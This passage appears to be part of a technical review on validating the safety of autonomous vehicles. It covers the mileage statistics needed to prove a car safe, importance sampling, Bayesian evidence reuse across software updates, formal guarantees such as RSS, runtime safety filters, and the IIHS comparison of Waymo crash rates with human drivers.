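Nidhi Kalra, whose later work on the cost of delay favoured early deployment, applied this reasoning to road deaths in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, treated each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the distance a car must cover without a death to match that rate is:

*n* = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

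A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This distance is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies during the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail, since it would cause three deaths on average over that distance.

| True death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
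| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |
| One hundredth | 0.03 | 97% |

A company that wants to show a modest improvement has a much harder task. If a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it will cause 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles where they would cause 3, and chance easily hides a difference that small. Over 5 billion miles the expected totals are 43 and 54. The number of deaths typically varies by about its own square root, here between 6 and 7, so the gap of 11 is just large enough to notice. Kalra and Paddock's formula is:

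*n* = λ [*z* / (*H* − λ)]²

*H* is the human death rate, λ is the car's true rate, and *z* depends on how much confidence the tester wants. For 95 per cent confidence, *z* is 1.645 and the required distance is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, a car that is 20 per cent safer has only an even chance of passing. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, Kalra and Paddock add 0.842 to *z*, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for the hundred cars.

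Smaller improvements take even more miles to demonstrate because the formula divides by the square of the gap *H* − λ. A 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles. By the same formula, a 10 per cent improvement, which Kalra and Groves thought enough to justify deployment, would take about 51 billion.

Measuring improvement in more common events takes less driving. The comparable distances for showing a 20 per cent improvement are 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Those distances looked impractical in 2016, but Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles. A fleet with fewer crashes will probably also cause fewer deaths, but this is an inference, because a new kind of driver may have a different mix of minor and fatal crashes.

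The calculations are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design, and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post on the limits of such calculations, Koopman (2025) adds that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their vehicles look safer. For example, they might compare their vehicles' driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

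### Zero collisions on a simulated highway

He and colleagues recorded no collisions for their new policy in any of six highway conditions. They tested each of its five trained networks over about 100 runs of at most 200 seconds. The published collision figures fit a total of 500 runs per condition, because every one of them is a multiple of 0.02, as averages over 50 groups of ten runs would be. The policy's average speed was about 31 metres per second. If every run lasted the full 200 seconds, one condition covers:

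5 × 100 × 200 s × 31 m/s = 3,100,000 m = 3,100 km

The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the collision rate of 3 per 3,100 kilometres, or about one every 1,000 kilometres. That bound is about 1,560 collisions per million miles, roughly 380 times a human crash rate of 4.06 per million miles.

The comparison is rough because the simulator counts any contact between vehicles on a highway, while the human rate comes from recorded crashes on real roads. The calculation also assumes independent runs and does not cover traffic that the simulator did not produce. The policy may be far safer than the bound, but a policy that crashed on average once every 3,000 kilometres, a terrible record for a human driver, would complete the same test without a collision more than a third of the time.

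Pooling the six conditions gives 18,600 kilometres and a bound of one collision per 6,200 kilometres, still more than 60 times the human rate. This bound would apply to a car that drove in light, normal and heavy traffic equally often and was under attack half the time. Both bounds also pool five networks, but a car would use only one. In a single condition, one network drove about 620 kilometres, which bounds its collision rate at about one per 200 kilometres.

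A single network would need about 190,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to the human crash rate. A fast simulator can produce that many, so researchers who want to make claims about rare collisions could run many more tests than the usual few hundred. Fan and colleagues' policy completed all 200 of its undisturbed left turns, but by the same arithmetic, that result is compatible with one collision in every 67 turns.

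### Making crashes more common on purpose

When some runs do end in a crash, testers can estimate the crash rate directly. If the crash probability is *p*, the typical relative error of an estimate from *n* ordinary runs is about:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(*np*)

A 10 per cent error therefore requires *np* = 100, or about 100 crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that takes 100 million runs, and the estimate will still miss the true rate by more than 10 per cent about one time in three. Short tests also tend to make a policy look safer than it is. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that rarity leads to underestimates that are extremely hard to detect. With 100,000 runs, for instance, a tester would see no crash about nine times in ten and might estimate the rate as zero.

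Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a situation *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulator, which statisticians call the proposal. The estimate is:

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

*I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight *p*/*q* makes each crash count for less if the tester made it more likely.

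Suppose a car crashes when, and only when, a pedestrian steps out while its camera lens is dirty. A pedestrian steps out in one run in 10,000 and the lens is independently dirty in one run in 100, so the crash rate is one in a million. If a tester makes each happen independently in one run in ten, one run in 100 ends in a crash. That is 10,000 times the real rate, so each crash gets a weight of 1/1,000 (for the pedestrian) × 1/10 (for the lens) = 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs the tester sees about 100 crashes, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. The relative error is again about 10 per cent, with 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

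The test needs so few runs because the tester knew what to make more common. Suppose the car also hits debris that falls from lorries, once in a million runs, and nobody thought to simulate more debris. The true crash rate is now two in a million. In 10,000 runs, the tester has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a debris crash, so the estimate will nearly always be about one in a million, with a misleadingly small estimated error. If a debris crash does occur, it has a weight of about 1 and the estimate jumps more than a hundredfold. These rare high estimates make the method right on average over endless repetitions, but a company that runs the test once will almost always get the low estimate.

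In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this failure in simulations of a car overtaking two others. They chose the dangerous manoeuvres using a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the car under test. When the surrogate drove more cautiously than the car, the tests omitted situations that were dangerous only for the car, and the estimate never reached the true crash rate. Combining a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate solved the problem for all three cars in the study, one of which used a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

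Wrong assumptions about real traffic also make the estimate wrong. In the pedestrian example, the estimate would be five times too low if lenses were dirty in one run in 20 on the road, rather than the assumed one in 100.

### Adversaries that keep count

Adversarial tests find crashes without showing how often they would happen. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency if the tester knows the natural probabilities of the events the adversary chooses among. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained such an adversary to control the policy's surroundings and weighted each step by how likely it would have been without interference. In a toy grid world where a policy failed about four times in 1,000, their method needed about 550 runs, compared with 19,300 for plain simulation.

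Training an adversary for realistic traffic is harder, because crashes are so rare that the adversary has almost nothing to learn from. The best-known solution is by Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Their method removes uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, gives the example of another driver running a red light. Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using the trained drivers as virtual background traffic. They reported that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster "without loss of unbiasedness". Unbiasedness here means that the weighted average still equals the crash rate in the modelled traffic, provided that the altered traffic can produce every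 kind of crash. It does not show how well the modelled traffic matches real streets.

Later methods adapt to the car under test. Yang and colleagues, who include Feng, use early results to set each surrogate's weight. Plain simulation needed between 70 and 157 million runs to estimate the three cars' crash rates to within about 30 per cent. A fixed, equal mixture of surrogates reduced this to between 1.9 and 5.7 million, and the adaptive mixture to between 1.5 and 3.7 million. The adaptive mixture therefore needed 43 to 46 times fewer runs than plain simulation, a saving far below the headline figures from 2023, though the tasks differed. One of the surrogates was also identical to one of the test cars, so the method had an easier start than it would with a company's undisclosed policy.

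Arief and colleagues instead trained a neural network to recognise dangerous situations, searched for the likeliest situations in each dangerous region, and sampled around them. This took 43 times fewer samples than plain simulation in one experiment and over 600 times fewer in a test of software that reads traffic signs. The estimate depends on the network having found every dangerous region, which is hard to verify for a policy whose failures nobody understands yet. The researchers also tested a variant that aims for an upper bound on the failure rate. A bound is safer if the network has missed a region, but less useful for choosing between two cars with similar records.

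These reductions in testing matter most in simulation, where the tester controls the traffic. On public roads, testers can't make pedestrians step out more often, so testing there still requires 275 million miles.

### Starting from prior evidence

The classical calculation assumes nothing is known about a car before the test begins, although its developer will have tested it extensively by then. Bayesian statistics includes this earlier knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as miles accumulate. The result is an actual probability that the car meets its target. However, nobody can justify a complete prior, and when a test contains few or no failures, the choice of prior largely determines the result.

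Zhao and colleagues, a group that includes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, therefore ask for much less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering target ε. The method then assumes the worst prior that fits this statement. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least:

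*C* = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In their example, *p* is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the car meets the target starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to roughly double the odds. A car that meets the target would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without killing anyone, while one just worse than human drivers would have a 47 per cent chance of doing so. Driving that distance without a death is therefore enough.

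The formula gives very different results for other starting points. Zhao and colleagues calculated the 10 and 90 per cent cases below, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
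| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how strongly the required mileage depends on the prior. Someone who is already 95 per cent sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs no road test to be 95 per cent sure that it is as safe as they are. Someone who starts at even odds needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's method requires.

Evidence for a strong prior would have to come from something other than the miles driven. Zhao and colleagues suggest a safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and has a simple job, such as stopping the car. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods, and it would protect passengers even when the learned policy failed. Waymo's onboard checking layer is AI-based, so it would be harder to verify this way. Simulation can contribute too, but a few hundred collision-free runs that do not rule out a collision every 1,000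 kilometres cannot justify 90 per cent confidence in a rate of one death in nine billion miles. Zhao and colleagues say that how to justify such strong priors is an unsolved problem.

The conservative method requires many more miles if deaths occur during the test. The group's later paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), considers a car that has caused 43 deaths and a claim that its death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate. The classical method needs about 5 billion miles to support the claim. The conservative Bayesian method needs 79 billion, even with 90 per cent prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people. That many deaths would be unlikely if the car were that safe, so the prior confidence no longer helps.

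The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either allow a planned movement or intervene. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous movement. If the log records only that it failed, and not how, an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing detail may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Filling in the detail is difficult because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

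A company needs less evidence for a smaller claim, such as how likely its cars are to get through a limited period without a failure. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and others on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys its cars in stages. It calculates this likelihood at each stage, and safe operation during the period justifies a larger deployment in the next stage. This limits the harm if the cars turn out to be dangerous, but the first passengers and the people around them still face a risk that nobody has measured well.

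### What an update does to old miles

The rule of three and its Bayesian alternative both assume that future miles will resemble past ones. Koopman points out that each software update, which might come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. The hundred cars in Kalra and Paddock's example drive about 420,000 miles a week. If their software changed weekly and each version had to be judged only on its own miles, a week without a death would give an upper bound on the death rate of about 650 times the human rate. Driving 275 million miles before the next update would take about 65,000 cars.

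*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test mileage supports a reliability claim only for the software version that drove it. Even a small update can introduce a new danger, as in the example of the retrained shuttle, though discarding all earlier mileage at each update seems wasteful, since most updates change little. Zhao and colleagues note that fatal crashes provide the most direct evidence about the death rate but also oblige the company to redesign the car, which can make that evidence obsolete.

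*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* offers a middle course. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The company replaces it with version B, which it believes is no worse. The new miles that version B needs for the same claim depend on how strong that belief is:

| Confidence that version B is no worse than A | New miles without a death |
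|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that version A needed from scratch because the assessor started with 90 per cent confidence that version A met a very demanding target. For version B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A. If the assessor had independent grounds for the same initial confidence in version B, a fresh assessment might need fewer miles.

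Changes in the surroundings have a similar effect. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the common practice of reusing old evidence in full or throwing it away. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse situations drops from 14 to 9 per cent. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous for the car. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

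A long history of improvement cannot show that the latest version of a company's driving software is safe. Zhao and colleagues applied statistical models of the improvement trend to 51 months of Waymo's public reports of disengagements, the occasions when control passed from the software to a human test driver. Once corrected for bias, the models gave useful forecasts of when the next disengagement would occur, but a bad update would not affect those forecasts until the next failure. Disengagements are also a poor substitute for crashes, because as a car improves, its test driver may pay less attention and miss moments that call for intervention.

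Simulation has an advantage here because a company can repeat the same tests on every version before release. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* lists accelerated simulation and libraries of regression tests, which check that old faults have not returned, among the possible grounds for believing an update is no worse. Raising confidence in this from 80 to 99 per cent would save about 150 million miles of driving. The remaining 19 million would still take the hundred cars more than ten months, and a company with weekly updates would release about 45 more versions in that time.

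## Formal guarantees and runtime safety layers

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, concluded in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that safety has to come from the car's design. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Testing a car against that target would take about 30 billion miles, and a company that updates its software every week cannot drive that far with each version.

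They did not think simulation could solve this problem. A simulator might predict one policy's crash rate perfectly and still fail to show that the next policy occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers.

Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines a careful driver's duties mathematically. It has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not assume right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It cannot prevent every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. A car could also meet this aim and still have a high injury rate, since one that braked hard at every shadow might be hit from behind many times without being at fault.

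### A following distance with a proof

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it reacts and then brakes less hard. The smallest safe gap is:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_f)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than *b*_f. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

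Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear and front cars brake at 4 and 8 m/s²:

*d* = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

If the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², perhaps because its brakes are worn, the required gap grows to 117 metres. On a slippery road that limited both cars to 2 m/s², 42 metres would be enough, because the front car would also take longer to stop. The required gap depends heavily on how the two cars' brakes compare, and the rear car cannot measure the front car's brakes.

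Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The rear car must then keep within the acceleration limit during its response time, and afterwards brake at *b*ᵣ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car may not set off into a dangerous situation. The proof that these rules prevent rear-end collisions is by induction. The car starts in a safe situation, and a collision can only follow a dangerous one. When a situation first becomes dangerous, the gap is still just large enough for the required response to prevent a collision. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for following and braking.

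Someone still has to choose the formula's parameter values. A designer who assumed the front car could stop instantly would drop the last term and keep 81.5 metres behind every vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to set reasonable values.

### A mask that can forbid braking

He and colleagues based the safety mask in their highway policy on a version of RSS in which cars build up their braking gradually. An action mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, which is easy when there are only five. At best, a mask proves that the policy will never take an action that the rules forbid. Whether this prevents crashes depends on the rules, which in this case are:

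- if the car ahead is too close, do not accelerate
- if the car behind is too close, do not brake
- if a car in the next lane is too close, ahead or behind, do not move into that lane

The first two rules can apply at the same time. Suppose a van is following too closely, the lanes on both sides are occupied, and the car ahead starts to brake. The mask then allows the car only to keep its current speed and lane. If all the vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, the gap ahead is 30 metres and the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², the masked car hits it after 3.9 seconds at a relative speed of 56 km/h. Even the policy's ordinary braking, at 2 m/s², would have reduced that to 32 km/h. If a lane had been free, the policy could have changed lanes, but the mask would not have required it to.

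Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned of a very similar problem. In their single-lane model, the rear driver is responsible for the gap, so the front car is always free to brake. They pointed out that if the front car had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the requirements could contradict each other and their method of proof would no longer work. The mask never requires the car to speed up, but it creates much the same conflict by preventing the car from braking.

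The mask also departs from RSS when no car is behind. RSS requires a car to brake once it is too close to the car ahead, whereas the mask only stops it from accelerating, so the policy may hold its speed while the gap shrinks. The policy's braking is fixed at 2 m/s², so a proof would need a safe distance based on that figure, such as the 117 metres in the example. For lane changes, the mask treats the sideways movement as instantaneous and multiplies the safe distance by a factor greater than one, but there is no proof that the factor is large enough. As printed, the rule for moving right checks the gap to the car ahead in the *left* lane, which is presumably a misprint, but a machine-checked proof can catch this kind of error.

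The rules may seldom have conflicted in the policy's collision-free simulations, because the simulated drivers normally kept their distance. The paper's title includes the phrase "safety guarantees", but its conclusion leaves theoretical guarantees of robustness and safety to future research.

One fix is to replace an unsafe action as well as forbid it. *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes a highway policy built at Ford with such a filter. When the car gets too close to a slower vehicle ahead, the filter selects holding speed, braking or braking hard, based on the time left before a collision. This choice does not depend on the car behind. The Ford engineers warn that such rules may be too cautious and may cover only the situations their designers considered, so they moved on to a more general method, control barrier functions.

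### Barrier functions and reachable sets

A control barrier function, *h*, gives each situation a safety margin, such as the clearance to the nearest wall. The margin is zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. At every step, a filter finds the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies:

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(now)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the discount factor. If the clearance is 10 metres and γ is 0.1, the clearance must be at least 9 metres after one step and 8.1 after two. It can shrink but never becomes negative, so the car stays safe as long as an action that satisfies the condition always exists and the filter's model of the car is correct. A small γ makes the filter intervene early, while a large one lets the policy get close to the safety limit before the filter intervenes.

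This proof holds for any policy, so the network can be any size. Finding a suitable *h* is the hard part, as it must account for whether the car can still stop or turn away in time. Finding one is feasible for a racetrack with fixed walls but much harder for a junction full of pedestrians.

Reachability analysis calculates which states a car can reach over the next few seconds. *SanDRA* (2025) uses it to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model. For each proposed action, the software calculates the states the car can reach without entering a forbidden state or breaking the specified traffic rules. If the action passes, a planner can look for a path within those states. The check takes the future positions of other road users as given. It also covers only a limited time, so the car needs a fail-safe plan for afterwards.

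Traditional reachability calculations are slow. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) replaces their most expensive part with a neural network, so that a car can run the safety check while driving. This may weaken the guarantee, because if the network underestimates where a vehicle could go, the check may pass a dangerous action. Guan and colleagues consider both reachability analysis and barrier functions hard to scale to end-to-end policies that drive from sensor data among many road users.

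### Proofs about the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove limits on the output of the policy network itself. Suppose a single neuron doubles its input, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. If the input lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the output must lie between 0 and 0.6. Bound propagation repeats this calculation through every layer to find a range that must contain the network's output. That range may be wider than the true one.

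Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied the method to four networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. The networks had 5,152 to 101,888 neurons. A separate controller held the speed at 32 kilometres per hour. There were two networks for each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial. One had trained only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

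The researchers blended a clear image with a foggy one from the same position to represent every strength of fog from none to full. They then calculated the largest average steering error that any combination of fog strengths could cause over a lap, and compared it with the error that would move the car the 67 centimetres to the edge of its lane. Each calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

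On the highway, the verification results for fog, night and low sun matched the driving tests for both networks. On the arterial, four of the six matched. The other two were for the network with broader training, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but did not pass verification. The verification allowed the fog to vary in density from point to point in whatever pattern did the most harm, and some of those patterns did push the error over the limit. The refusals were therefore correct for the conditions verified, which were harder than those in the driving tests.

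A more troubling result came from the arterial, where the network trained in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in full fog, although its calculated error was only 69 per cent of the limit. The calculated error went just over the limit at 41 per cent fog, but nobody had driven the car in fog of that strength. Ghalan and colleagues present this as a failure that the method found between the test cases. But the method did not predict the failures seen in full fog, so the average steering error evidently misses part of what makes a car leave its lane. The proof covers only that average. The link between the average and staying in the lane is an approximation, with one constant that the researchers fitted to the highway laps.

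These networks are small and control only steering. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) judge that such methods do not scale to the large networks in modern driving systems. Guan and colleagues also find that formal verification of end-to-end policies is much less developed than benchmarking.

### When an assumption is wrong

All these proofs apply to a model of the car and its surroundings. In the RSS example, the rear car keeps 56.5 metres away on the assumption that the front car cannot brake harder than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at up to 23 km/h. If the rear car brakes at only 2 m/s² instead of the assumed 4, it can hit the front car at up to 56 km/h. If its perception misses the front car, the formula offers no protection.

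Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested a safety filter that overestimated friction. A learned policy drove a simulated racing car on unfamiliar tracks, with a barrier-function filter designed for a friction coefficient of 1.05. The researchers then lowered the friction to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. Each crash count in the table is out of 60 laps.

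| Filter | Crashes, friction as assumed | Crashes, lower friction | Lap time, friction as assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | 23.6 s |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 10 | 30.4 s |
| Cautious (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 0 | 31.4 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 0 | 30.2 s |

When the friction matched the assumption, the filters prevented every crash, but laps took nearly 30 per cent longer than the 15 laps the unfiltered policy completed. At the lower friction, the proof no longer applied to any of the filters. The cautious filter still prevented every crash because its extra margin happened to be large enough.

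Defenders of formal methods can reply that a car can monitor the assumptions behind its formal guarantees. It can estimate tyre grip, compare its sensors with one another, and slow down when something looks wrong. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model to measure how well simulated driving agrees with that model. Monitoring works best for conditions that change slowly, such as a road getting wet. It is less useful when the car ahead brakes harder than expected, because the gap may already be too short. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same system will miss the pedestrian too.

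The last filter in the table adjusts γ according to how familiar the sensor readings look. At the lower friction, it completed all 60 laps and was half a second per lap faster than the cautious filter. But its monitor could not detect friction. It made the filter cautious at sharp corners, where low friction was also dangerous, because their shape was unfamiliar. On an icy stretch of familiar track, the filter would presumably not have become cautious. Borquez and Fisac acknowledge that a deployed system generally cannot detect when its filter's assumptions stop holding.

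*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar divide across the research it reviews. Methods for handling physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, whereas methods for handling unfamiliar scenes, and objects whose meaning the car may misread, rely heavily on testing.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised that perception systems would make mistakes and proposed using independent sensing systems that check each other. They claimed that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate their target of one death per billion hours. The rule of three shows how this could work. If each of two systems completes 100,000 hours without a dangerous error, the upper bound on its error rate is about one per 33,000 hours. If their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour less than once in a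 billion hours. But heavy rain might blind both at once, and 100,000 hours of data cannot show that such joint failures are as rare as the calculation requires. Statistical testing is therefore still needed to find out how often the assumptions fail.

### The cost of a safety layer

Runtime assurance leaves the learned policy in control most of the time and adds a simpler component that can override it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains the classic design, which combines a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

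Bansal and colleagues built such a layer around TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model, in the CARLA simulator. The layer finds obstacles by applying geometric rules to lidar data. It is certain to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and this guarantee determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. To simulate the model missing an obstacle, they recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each test ten times.

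| System | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a crash | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the older safety layer | 0 | 1 |
| With the new safety layer | 0 | 7 |

The older layer prevented every crash, but it also stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. The new layer uses the driving model's lane estimates to identify which obstacles are in the way, and usually only releases the throttle for those beside the lane. Successful runs took about 15 seconds with either layer, compared with 10.5 seconds without one. When the obstacle was in the lane, both layers stopped the car and it never finished the route. In a separate test, a planner that could change its path in response to the safety layer's warnings completed 29 of 39 runs.

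The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still or move away and that the sensors work. The new layer also relies on correct lane estimates. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent functions. But one network produces both from the same sensor data, so glare or fog could cause errors in both at once. They also say the safety layer must not use any component whose errors can corrupt the obstacle detector, and a shared part of the network seems to be such a component.

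A safety layer can also be a learned network, but it then lacks a formal guarantee. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor to predict from a planner's internal data whether the planned path would lead to a collision. In simulated emergencies, braking whenever the monitor raised an alarm cut the collision rate of the planner UniAD from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent.

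The monitor's main drawback is false alarms. In the emergencies, about half of the plans led to a collision, and with the alarm threshold set to catch half of those, 95 per cent of alarms were correct. On recordings of ordinary driving, with the threshold again set to catch half of the collisions, only 46.5 to 63.1 per cent of alarms were correct, depending on the planner. The share would be lower still on real roads, because dangerous plans should be much rarer there. The emergency results imply a false alarm on about 2.7 per cent of safe plans. At that rate, if one plan in 1,000 was dangerous, the monitor would raise about 50 false alarms for every collision it caught. Braking to a standstill each time would be intolerable for passengers and dangerous for the traffic behind.

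Gentler interventions may reduce this drawback. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) adjusts the policy's planned path only when a network estimates that future safety is falling. In one hazardous scenario, the system intervened three times, then returned control to the original policy for the rest of the drive. Computing time appears to be a smaller problem. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports that a cruise-control policy and its filter together take about 2 milliseconds per step, although this was not measured on a car's own computer. It also cautions that its emergency-braking example does not show that the fallback keeps the car safe.

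A car can be safe at every step and still fail to complete its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime checks look for immediate dangers such as collisions. They do not test whether a command leaves the car able to reach its remaining stops, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget for the trip.

Guan and colleagues warn that an overcautious monitor can make a car freeze, and that a filter can hide a planner's weaknesses. They ask researchers to report what triggers a safety layer, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and rule-breaking. The paper by He and colleagues does not report how often their mask removed the action the policy would otherwise have chosen.

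## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

A crash record covers a whole service on real roads, including the staff who help the cars remotely, so researchers can use it without assuming that a simulator is accurate or that a formal model holds. But to judge safety from it, they need to know how far the cars drove and how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Waymo is the only operator that publishes detailed driverless mileage, so most of what researchers know about driverless crash rates is about that company.

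### Fifty million miles, coded by hand

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published the most thorough outside comparison of automated cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts from the crash reports that the federal regulator NHTSA has required from operators of automated cars since 2021. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any physical contact, including one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers rarely report such minor contact to the police, so comparing these reports directly with police records would make automated cars look much more dangerous than they are.

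The researchers therefore filtered the reports in stages. They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that involved no real crash, or in which a person was driving. They read the written account of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the costly sensors and the company's name on the car. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the other cases. They kept the 159 crashes they coded "yes" or "maybe". Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

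Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, none of them on freeways, and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. The researchers calculated the rate for human drivers by dividing police-reported crashes by federal mileage estimates for the same metropolitan areas, again leaving out freeways. That rate was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

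| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

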